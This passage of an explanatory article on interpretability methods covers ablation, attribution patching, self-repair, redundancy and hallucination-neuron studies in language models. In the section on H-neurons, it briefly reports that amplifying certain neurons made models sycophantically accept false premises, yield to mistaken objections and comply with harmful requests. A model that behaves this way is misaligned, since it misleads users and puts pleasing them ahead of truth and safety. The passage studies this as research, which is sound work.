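| Saturation | min(1, 3h₁ + h₂) | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundancy | Larger of h₁ and h₂ | 1 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Both | min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancellation | h₁ − h₂, where h₂ copies h₁ | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ablation reveals the effect of h₁ that the derivative misses under saturation. With redundancy, ablating h₁ wrongly suggests that it is unused, although the derivative happens to indicate correctly that it is in use. With cancellation, even removing both units leaves y unchanged. To see the effect of h₁, the researcher must remove it while holding h₂ at its usual value, which lowers y from 0 to −1.

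### Derivatives as straight-line estimates

A derivative can estimate the effect of a large change only by assuming that the output follows a straight line:

estimated change in y = ∂y/∂h × (new value of h − old value of h)

An early use of derivatives was the saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map of what the network has learned should change as this happens. Plain gradient maps did, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that gives sharper pictures, still produced much the same maps after the later layers were random. Its maps looked convincing largely because they traced the edges in the photograph.

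Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the weights. Plain gradients pass it, yet they are still zero wherever the output is saturated. The integrated gradients that CODEC uses, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, can avoid this because they average the derivative along a straight line from a baseline:

credit to hᵢ = (hᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂y/∂hᵢ along the line

For y = min(1, h₁ + h₂) and a baseline of zero, both derivatives are 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so each unit receives 0.5. Other baselines give different values.

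| Baseline for h₁ and h₂ | y at the baseline | Credit to h₁ | Credit to h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All of these credits are correct, but each baseline defines a different question, because the credits always add up to the difference between y on this input and y at the baseline. The last row matters in practice because the average activation is a common baseline. If each unit is 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, its average is 0.5, and integrated gradients with that baseline gives both units zero credit.

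### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses the same straight-line formula to approximate activation patching. The "new value" is the component's activation on a second input, and y is usually the loss or the score of an answer. On a 1,024-token prompt, a 70-billion-parameter language model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching them exactly would take a separate run for each (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*). Attribution patching estimates all the effects with two forward passes and one backward pass.

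Kramár and colleagues were mainly concerned with false negatives, which are important components with low estimates. Researchers can easily catch false positives by running exact patching on the highest-ranked components, but they rarely check the lowest-ranked ones. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of false negatives.

First, gradients can miss large effects when attention is saturated. An attention head distributes weights that add up to 1 over the earlier tokens. If only one token's score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat where the weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose a patch lowers the score from 8 to −2. The weight falls from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the slope at the starting point is only 0.0003, so the straight-line estimate is a fall of about 0.003. Recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network fixes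 this. Doing so for all the heads together takes less compute than two extra forward runs.

The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the straight-line estimate of the indirect part is 10 per cent too large, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which makes the neuron look ten times less important than it is.

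Kramár and colleagues break up such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. They add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer network, blocking the later layer in the example gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and the other ten passes give 0.01 each. The result is 1.10/11, or 0.10. It matches the true effect only by coincidence, but the neuron is no longer missed in the ranking.

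In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the most important components with far less computation than the alternatives and missed only a small minority. The attention repair made a large difference to the estimates for attention components. The repair for cancellation helped most on single pairs of prompts, because a cancellation on one prompt often disappears in an average over many. Kramár and colleagues also patched random subsets of the low-ranked components to estimate how large a missed effect might be.

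### How accurate are gradient estimates now?

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of attribution patching directly by comparing it with exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error varied from 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

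Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to curvature in the network after the patched component. Earlier repairs had corrected for the nonlinearity at the component itself, which turned out to be almost unrelated to the error. Their correction adds the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected estimate = gradient × change + ½ × (second derivative) × change²

For a component with many coordinates, the second term is a quadratic form, and one more backward pass can compute it. A multi-step version splits the change into smaller parts and corrects each one. The table gives the errors for four of the tasks. In the name task, the model must work out which of two people receives something, and in the fact task, it must recall a fact.

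| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The correction works well when the patch is small enough for the Taylor series to be accurate. In Pythia-410M the patch was too large, and a one-step correction made the estimate much worse. On facts, the error remained large in every model tested. Integrated gradients were about as accurate as the five-step correction in most of the smaller models, but applying them to each head of an 8-billion-parameter model would have taken about 25 days of GPU time per task.

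*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that a few components carry most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. Patching a few well-chosen components exactly therefore removes most of the error, and the measured errors can also help correct the remaining estimates.

Neither approach would help with y = min(1, h₁ + h₂). The second derivatives at the starting point are also zero, so the one-step correction adds nothing. More fundamentally, all these methods approximate the effect of patching one component at a time, and here that effect is zero for each unit, so even a perfect approximation would miss them both.

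### Causes that have a substitute

Patching and ablation rest on the philosopher David Lewis's idea of causal dependence, which Mueller and colleagues quote in their survey. An event depends causally on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened otherwise. Taken literally, this test implies that y being 1 depends on neither h₁ nor h₂, the units that produce it, because y would still have been 1 if only one of them had been inactive.

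Philosophers call such an effect overdetermined. Aaron Mueller, the survey's lead author, argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that interpretability research is predictably biased because counterfactual tests can miss all the causes of an effect when each is sufficient on its own. He adds that counterfactual dependence need not be transitive. The output may depend on a later unit, and that unit may depend on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier one. Testing each link separately can therefore produce a diagram of a mechanism whose first part makes no difference to the output.

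Reversing the direction of the test helps with overdetermination. On an input where h₁ and h₂ are both 0, y is 0, and copying an activation of 1 into either unit raises y to 1. Kramár and colleagues explain that copying activations from a reference prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying them from the normal run into the reference run tests whether it is sufficient. Here, each unit is sufficient and neither is necessary. If a behaviour needs both units, as a product does, each is necessary but not sufficient, so researchers who don't yet know the mechanism need both tests.

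### What should replace the activation?

Removing a unit means setting it to some other value, and the result can depend on which value is chosen. Suppose again that h₁ and h₂ are both 1 on half the inputs and both 0 on the other half. The table gives the value of y after each intervention, for an input where both units are originally 1.

| Replacement | y after replacing one unit | y after replacing both |
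|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 0 |
| Average activation (0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Values from one random input | 1 | 0.5 on average |

Zero ablation measures how much the output changes when the units are set to zero. Mean ablation measures how much the output depends on how far the units are from their average values. Resample ablation replaces their values with those from another input, which measures how much the output depends on what is specific to the current input. Replacing both units with their average leaves y at 1, so even a joint ablation can miss this mechanism if the replacement value is high enough to keep the output saturated.

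Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three kinds of ablation on one scale. They study pairs of statements that differ only in whether they are true, and measure an intervention's dose by how far it moves a neuron from its value on one statement towards its value on the other. The normal value counts as +1, the point halfway between the two as 0, and a complete swap as −1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Setting it to 0 during the true statement is a dose of −2, which takes the neuron past its value on the false statement. If the activations are instead 1 and −1, setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of 0. The same ablation can therefore remove a signal in one neuron and more than reverse it in another.

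### States the network never enters

An intervention can also create combinations of activations that never occur on real inputs. If h₁ and h₂ are equal on every real input, changing only one of them makes them differ, and training did not determine how later layers should respond when they do.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common kinds of intervention in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Whether this matters depends on the claim. The result is unaffected if the unnatural part of the activation has no effect on later layers, but that part can switch on a pathway that normal inputs never activate.

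Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units whose activations add up to a score. A positive score means class A. To turn an input of class B into class A, they add the average difference between the two classes to the previous layer's activations.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first type | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second type | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
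| Class B, both types | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first type, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second type, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch succeeds for both types of class B input. For the first type, it works entirely through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. For the second, it works through unit 1, as a real class A input might. Someone who measured only the score would think both successes confirm the same mechanism.

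The problem also affects patches to subspaces. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed that such a patch can work through a dormant pathway. Suppose three units have activations a = x, b = 0 and c = x, and the output is y = 2b + c. The output equals x, and only c carries x to it, because a has no outgoing weight and b never varies. Now patch the direction in which a and b rise together from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0. This sets a and b to 0.5 each and leaves c at 0, so y becomes 2 × 0.5 = 1, the same as if the whole input had changed.

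The patch changes the output exactly as intended, yet the network does not use this direction to compute y. The direction correlates with x because of unit a and affects y because of unit b. Grant and colleagues point out that b's new value is a divergence by definition, since b never varies on natural inputs. A search for the subspace with the strongest effect could well select such a direction.

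As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a penalty to the subspace search, and this kept the patched activations closer to natural ones. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, small penalties reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful. But Grant and colleagues warn that a smaller divergence does not rule out hidden pathways. In the three-unit example, checking whether b ever takes the value 0.5 on real inputs would reveal the problem.

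### How later layers compensate

In a language model, removing one component often changes what later components do. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that required it to recall facts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect also includes how later layers respond.

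Compensation was strongest for ablations in the middle layers, where later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. A later attention layer contributed more than usual, and some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation. The model learned these backups without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

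In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads on ordinary text and measured "self-repair" as the gap between a head's direct effect and its total effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but on average it offset only part of the direct effect, and it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the correct word's score rose after they removed a head that had been adding to it.

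Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation step. Entropy neurons increase the divisor in this step, but removing a head usually reduces it, so every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the remaining contributions grow by 2 per cent. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which grows to 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

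The replacement value also affects how often ablation shrinks the normalisation divisor. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor shrank on 91 per cent of the tokens tested under resample ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation step fixed.

Compensation also occurs when components are damaged but still active. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it after reducing the numerical precision of the weights in selected attention heads. In an ablation of ten heads in GPT-2 XL, compensation added a total of 0.97 to the answer's score, and 0.51 of that came from heads and MLP layers outside the groups the study singled out.

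### Backups, or brakes that come off?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair happens mostly because later units stop opposing the main component when it fails, rather than because a backup switches on. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers then examined 81 later units, chosen because their outgoing weights promoted or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed in proportion to the size of the intervention on the main neurons, and for 52 of those 68 it moved in the opposite direction.

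Most of these 52 "counterweights" already opposed the correct answer in the undamaged model, and their opposition weakened as the main signal did. The change followed a straight line, which also predicted the results of intermediate doses reasonably well. A unit that switched on only when the signal disappeared would have stayed flat and then risen. The result covers a narrow task and units selected for their vocabulary, so it may not describe all self-repair. Normalisation, for instance, accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation in the cases checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate would suggest.

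*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that opposition between components is normal. It compares the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the model's running total. In five of seven language model families, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had added. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

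If components oppose each other in ordinary runs, cancellation is not rare. A component can then have a large direct effect but a small total effect on most inputs, and neither effect alone is enough to describe its role. In an example from Rushing and Nanda, one component adds x to a word's score, and a later component that depends on it subtracts 0.7x. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 0.3x, which is its correct total effect but understates the x it contributes directly.

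### What this means for pairs of units

The most obvious units that single-unit ablations miss are near-copies, since each can make up for the loss of the other. If two units are highly correlated and ablating either one alone has little effect, neither may matter, or each may be able to replace the other.

Comparing sensitivities does not settle the matter either. With both activations at 1, the units in h₁ + h₂ have derivatives of 1, and so do the units in h₁ × h₂. Their sensitivities are identical, but in the sum each unit's effect is independent of the other, while in the product each has an effect only if the other is active. The test is to remove the units separately and then together, as with A and C in the small network, and calculate an interaction term:

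interaction = (fall without both) − (fall without h₁) − (fall without h₂)

| Output, with h₁ = h₂ = 1 | Derivatives | Fall without h₁ | Fall without h₂ | Fall without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ + h₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| h₁ × h₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| min(1, h₁ + h₂) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A positive interaction means removing both units does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, which is typical of redundancy. A negative interaction means the damage overlaps, as it does when a computation needs both units. The second derivative of the output estimates the interaction for small changes, but it is zero in the last row, so it misses the redundancy too.

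Whether two units interact also depends on how the researcher measures the output. Suppose each unit adds 2 to the score of an answer, and a score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 0.98. The units don't interact in their effect on the score. But removing one lowers the probability by 0.10 and removing both lowers it by 0.48, which is 0.28 more than the two separate drops combined. This interaction arises because the conversion from scores to probabilities saturates near 1.

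### Finding a dormant backup

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied joint ablation to a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small. Given the text "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model has to predict "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the answer. The model normally scores "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John", and removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

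Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a single unit's activation, derivative and ablation effect in the intact network can always identify a backup. For example, suppose a main unit p has an activation of 1, and its backup b is 0 when p is 1 but rises to 1 when p is removed. A third unit, n, is always 0, and the output is p + b + n. In the intact network, b and n both have an activation of 0, an output derivative of 1 and an ablation effect of 0, so they get the same score. But b contributes to the output once p is removed, and n never does.

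Their method therefore measures the effect of ablating each candidate twice, once with the main components present and once with them removed, and ranks candidates by how much the effect increases. It ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact network. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method ranked the backups no better than chance, so it was detecting a relationship with the name movers rather than a general response to damage.

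Ahmad and colleagues described the same mechanism differently. Seven of the ten heads they could test behaved as counterweights, which already pushed against the answer in the intact model. If this description is right, the backups are not fully dormant. But scores computed on the intact network had only modest success, which suggests that what the backups do before ablation is hard to recognise as a sign of what they will do afterwards.

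### The cost of testing combinations

Gong and colleagues keep the number of runs manageable because they already know which components to remove first. Without that knowledge, a researcher has to search through pairs of components. GPT-2 medium's 98,304 neurons form about 4.8 billion pairs, and each pair needs its own joint ablation on every prompt. Zhang and Wang note that even when the interactions are estimated from second derivatives, the number of calculations still grows with the square of the number of components.

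Testing pairs of units may not be enough either. If y = min(1, h₁ + h₂ + h₃) and all three units are 1, removing any one or two of them doesn't change y, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Only removing all three reveals the mechanism. A layer of 1,000 units contains about 166 million groups of three, and the total number of groups of all sizes doubles with each additional unit.

Correlation helps narrow the search for units to ablate together, because near-copies are natural candidates. It is less useful for finding a backup that stays inactive on normal inputs, since a unit whose activation does not vary has no correlation with anything.

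Removing random groups of units is another way to look for redundancy without testing every combination. Kramár and colleagues used random groups to estimate the effects of single components, comparing runs in which a component was in the group with runs in which it was not. They assumed that effects roughly add up, and treated interactions as a source of bias, but that bias can help detect redundant units. If each group is a random half of the units, half the groups that remove h₁ also remove h₂. In the two-unit example, y is therefore 0.5 lower on average when h₁ is in the group than when it is not, although removing h₁ alone has no effect. This difference shows that h₁ matters, but finding its substitute still requires a joint ablation.

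## When are neuron statistics good evidence, and what must be added?

The weaknesses of observation and intervention matter most when a researcher wants to identify a mechanism. Many useful questions about a network don't require identifying one, and statistics on the network's internal activity are enough to answer some of them.

### Predicting how a network will generalise

One such question is how a network will behave on inputs unlike its training data. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, found that attention patterns could predict this behaviour in small transformers. They presented the result as a challenge to the common view that only interventions can explain a model's behaviour. Several of the same researchers extended the work to 270 transformers in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025).

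The models learned to judge whether strings of brackets were valid, and two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point in the string. For example, "())(" passes the first rule but fails the second. The training data contained no strings that passed only the counting rule, so a model could score 99 per cent or more with either rule. Li and colleagues used 1,000 such strings to find out which rule each model had learned.

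Some models had attention heads that separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all others. The search for these heads used only strings of the kind in the training data. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on the new strings, and the attention patterns improved on predictions made from the training settings alone.

Li and colleagues then forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. As expected, models with heads that always focused on the violations became worse at applying the nesting rule. But models with a second type of head, whose focus depended on the end of the string, became better at it. The presence of this second type therefore predicted that a model would apply the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves hindered it.

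This correlation is across models, whereas most of those discussed so far are across inputs to a single model. It helps to infer which rule another model with a similar design and training has probably learned. It would be a poor guide to editing, since strengthening the second type of head would probably weaken the rule it predicts. The method needs many comparable models, which is practical only at small scale, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks rarely offer two such clear-cut rules.

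Ablation on familiar inputs would have been a poor substitute. Forcing equal attention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and the size of a model's drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the new strings.

### Recognising related models

A company that releases a model's weights may want to know whether a competitor's supposedly original model is a modified copy. *FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) fingerprints a model by its groups of neurons that are active together. It finds these groups with independent component analysis (ICA), which treats each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of a few hidden signals that are as statistically independent as possible. Each group, or "functional network", consists of the neurons with large weights on one signal.

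The method finds 64 functional networks in each of two models, using the same ten Wikipedia texts. For each network, it averages the neurons' activity at every token, which gives a curve for each text. It then pairs every network in one model with every network in the other, calculates the rank correlation between their curves for each text, averages over the texts, and reports the highest average.

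| Models compared | Fingerprint score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and Llemma, a Llama 2 model trained on 700 billion further tokens | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and versions with half the parameters removed | 0.50 to 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B | 0.38 |
| Llama 2 7B chat and OpenLLaMA, which has the same design but separate training | 0.21 |

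This test needs the shared input that confounds claims about mechanisms, because it measures only whether two models respond alike to the same text. The result doesn't depend on what any group of neurons does. Ordinary CKA was less useful here, giving 0.91 to two models from different families that scored 0.32 on the fingerprint.

Each score is the highest of 4,096 values, so unrelated models can score well above zero. The 7-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models scored 0.54, which suggests that similar training can raise the score even without copied weights. A high score is therefore a good reason to investigate a model's origin, but it does not prove copying.

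### Screening for candidates

Statistics are also useful for deciding which experiments to run. Suppose 500 of the 499,500 pairs in a layer of 1,000 units interact. Suppose also that 40 per cent of the interacting pairs correlate above 0.8, but only 1 per cent of the others do. Testing only the pairs above 0.8 would take 5,190 joint ablations, and 200 of the tested pairs would interact. That is 3.9 per cent of the tests, compared with 0.1 per cent for pairs chosen at random.

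In this example, the screen makes each experiment nearly 40 times more likely to find an interacting pair, although 96 per cent of the highly correlated pairs do not interact. It also misses 300 of the 500 interacting pairs. A researcher who tests only the candidates will never discover this, so it's worth testing a random sample of the rejected pairs too. The experiments should also use new inputs, because a pair chosen for its high correlation on one dataset will tend to have a lower correlation on the next.

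### "Functional networks" in language models

The fingerprint builds on *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which made a stronger claim. The study applied ICA to three language models and concluded that they contain recurring functional networks like those in the human brain, and that these networks are crucial to performance.

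The evidence that the networks recur is mixed. Liu and colleagues extracted ten template networks from one set of texts and looked for similar networks in 100 further texts of each of four kinds. They counted two networks as similar if the neurons they shared made up more than 20 per cent of all the neurons in the two combined. Two networks of 30 neurons reach 20 per cent by sharing ten. In GPT-2, some templates had over 100 matches for a single kind of text. In ChatGLM3-6B, the largest model, all ten templates together had only 19 matches across all four kinds. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few, which may be right but needs testing.

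Masking the networks in GPT-2 had a large effect.

| Neurons masked in GPT-2 | Accuracy on news topics | Accuracy on film-review sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 91.6% |
| 15% chosen at random | 84.9% | 90.8% |
| All ten functional networks (under 2%) | 55.6% | 54.4% |

The damage also varied between networks. Masking one network of 36 neurons lowered accuracy on news topics to 57.5 per cent, while masking another of 72 neurons lowered it only to 84.7 per cent.

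Random masking is a weak control here because ICA favours neurons whose activity varies most, unless the researcher rescales the neurons first. The procedure Liu and colleagues describe does not include this step. Each hidden signal has a variance of 1, so a neuron's weight on a signal is its correlation with the signal multiplied by its own standard deviation. If two neurons both correlate at 0.5 with a signal but have standard deviations of 10 and 1, their weights are 5 and 0.5, and a cut-off of 1 selects only the first. Transformers often have a few very large coordinates, and masking these could do a lot of damage whether or not they form a network. A fairer control would mask the same number of neurons, from the same layers and with similar variances.

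In the other two models, masking the networks made performance collapse almost completely. Qwen2.5-3B scored zero on five of seven tests. Guessing on the sentiment test would give the right answer about half the time, so a score of zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. This is evidence of general damage to its ability to produce text, and we can learn little from it about what the masked neurons normally do. The main text gives a random-masking control only for GPT-2.

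Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping only the neurons in the networks. With finer decompositions, GPT-2 needed 1,606 of its 9,216 neurons to match its normal accuracy on news topics. This supports the claim that the selected neurons are important, but the same question about high-variance neurons applies.

None of these experiments tests whether the neurons in a network work together. One neuron in a group of 36 could cause the whole loss, while the others are just active at the same time. To find out, researchers would have to mask the neurons separately and jointly, and compare groups within a network with equally damaging groups drawn from several networks. Another limitation is that the "neurons" in this study are coordinates of MLP block outputs, where the choice of axes may be partly arbitrary.

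### Hallucination neurons

The second case began with a more careful use of statistics. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate. They sampled answers to trivia questions, labelled them right or wrong, and measured each neuron's contribution as the size of the vector it adds divided by the size of its layer's total output. They then trained a classifier to predict wrong answers from these contributions, using a penalty (explained below) that sets most of the classifier's weights to zero. They called the neurons with positive weights "H-neurons".

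Fewer than 0.1 per cent of neurons were enough to detect many hallucinations. The table compares classifiers using the selected neurons with classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist.

| Model | Neurons selected | Trivia: selected / random | Biomedical: selected / random | Invented things: selected / random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
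| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.035% | 78.4% / 61.7% | 75.5% / 59.4% | 91.1% / 80.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6% / 65.2% | 72.0% / 61.8% | 95.9% / 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1% / 56.1% | 66.0% / 52.9% | 43.1% / 50.6% |

Apart from the failure of Llama 3.1 8B on invented things, this is good evidence that the selected neurons carry a useful signal.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, give in to mistaken objections and comply with harmful requests. They concluded that the neurons drive "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying the user ahead of truth or safety. The trend was not smooth in every model, and they suggested that strong amplification may have pushed activations outside their normal range.

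In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested whether these results identify particular neurons. They studied Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, using three sets of questions. They kept a question only if all ten of the model's sampled answers were right or all ten were wrong, which gave cleaner labels but fewer examples.

The classifier could still detect hallucinations. Detection was measured by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen correct answer (0.5 is chance). For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA (general trivia), 0.97 on BioASQ (biomedicine) and 0.63 on NQ-Open (questions from web searches). However, the neurons used to get these scores were far from unique.

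| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resamples | Also among the top neurons under an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The third column ignores the sign of the correlation. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had at least one close substitute among those the classifier left out. For the fourth column, Cavus and colleagues repeated the selection on five random resamples of the training data. They calculated the overlap between two selections as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either. An overlap of 0.47 between two sets of ten means they share about six neurons. The last column compares the selected neurons with the highest-ranked ones under a different penalty.

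### Why the selection is not unique

The penalties explain these results. A classifier with an L1 penalty minimises its prediction error plus a constant times the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + …. If two neurons are identical, giving one a weight of 1 and the other 0 produces the same predictions and the same penalty as giving each 0.5, so the split is arbitrary. An L2 penalty uses the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 for the first split and 0.5 for the second, so the classifier divides the weight equally.

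If two neurons are similar but not identical, L1 often keeps only the one that fits the sample slightly better. The table gives an example with linear regression, which is easier to calculate than the classifiers in these studies. The two neurons correlate with each other at 0.95, all variables have a variance of 1, and the penalty constant is 0.3. In the first sample, neuron 1 correlates with hallucination at 0.50 and neuron 2 at 0.48. In the second sample, these two correlations are swapped, which can easily happen by chance with a few hundred examples.

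| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 weight, first sample | 0.20 | 0 |
| L1 weight, second sample | 0 | 0.20 |
| L2 weight, first sample | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| L2 weight, second sample | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The two L1 models' predictions correlate at 0.95, but the models select no neurons in common. Neither selection depends on the outgoing weights, so a selected neuron could have no effect on the answer. Cavus and colleagues cite a 2005 paper by Zou and Hastie, who described this instability and proposed combining the L1 and L2 penalties.

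Low overlap between the L1 selection and the L2 ranking is a sign that the signal is spread over correlated neurons, and does not mean that the L1 neurons are bad. If 20 near-copies share the weight under L2, each gets only a small part of it and may rank below a less informative neuron that has no copies.

### Do hallucination neurons transfer?

Cavus and colleagues also compared the neurons selected for different question datasets. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance for such small sets drawn from 348,160 neurons. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none.

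The classifiers transferred better than the individual neurons. One trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, although the two sets had no neurons in common. Average AUROC fell only from 0.83 within datasets to 0.73 between them. But the classifiers' cut-offs often failed. The NQ-Open classifier ranked the biomedical answers well, but its balanced accuracy in labelling them was 54 per cent, close to chance.

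Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much weaker transfer. They tested five models on six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral reasoning and code vulnerabilities. Average AUROC fell from 0.78 within a domain to 0.56 between domains. The wider range of tasks probably explains at least part of the difference, since Cavus and colleagues used only factual questions.

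Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains and has no single mechanism. Their results suggest that a detector needs recalibrating for each domain. But unstable selection could also contribute to the classifier's poor transfer between domains. If L1 picks a neuron that correlates with the real cause in legal questions but not in questions about code, the classifier will fail on code even if the cause is the same in both.

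The interventions by Cavus and colleagues leave the neurons' role unclear. If the selected neurons cause hallucinations, suppressing them should make Gemma more accurate on trivia. Instead, accuracy fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered it, to 49.0 per cent. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2 per cent, so only about one percentage point of the fall was specific to the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues report statistically significant effects, but they tested suppression against the normal model, not against the random controls.

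Their scoring counted refusals as wrong answers, which might explain the direction of the change. If suppression made the model refuse more often, as Gao and colleagues would predict, it could lower accuracy. Counting refusals separately would test this. To find out whether the selected neurons are special, researchers could also suppress close substitutes for them, a control that Cavus and colleagues propose for future work.

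### Matching claims to evidence

Both cases began with a real statistical pattern and ended with a claim about function. To prevent such jumps, Joshi and colleagues propose using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder, in which evidence for one step does not justify a claim on the next. Observations support claims about association, interventions support claims about the effects of changes, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in one particular case.

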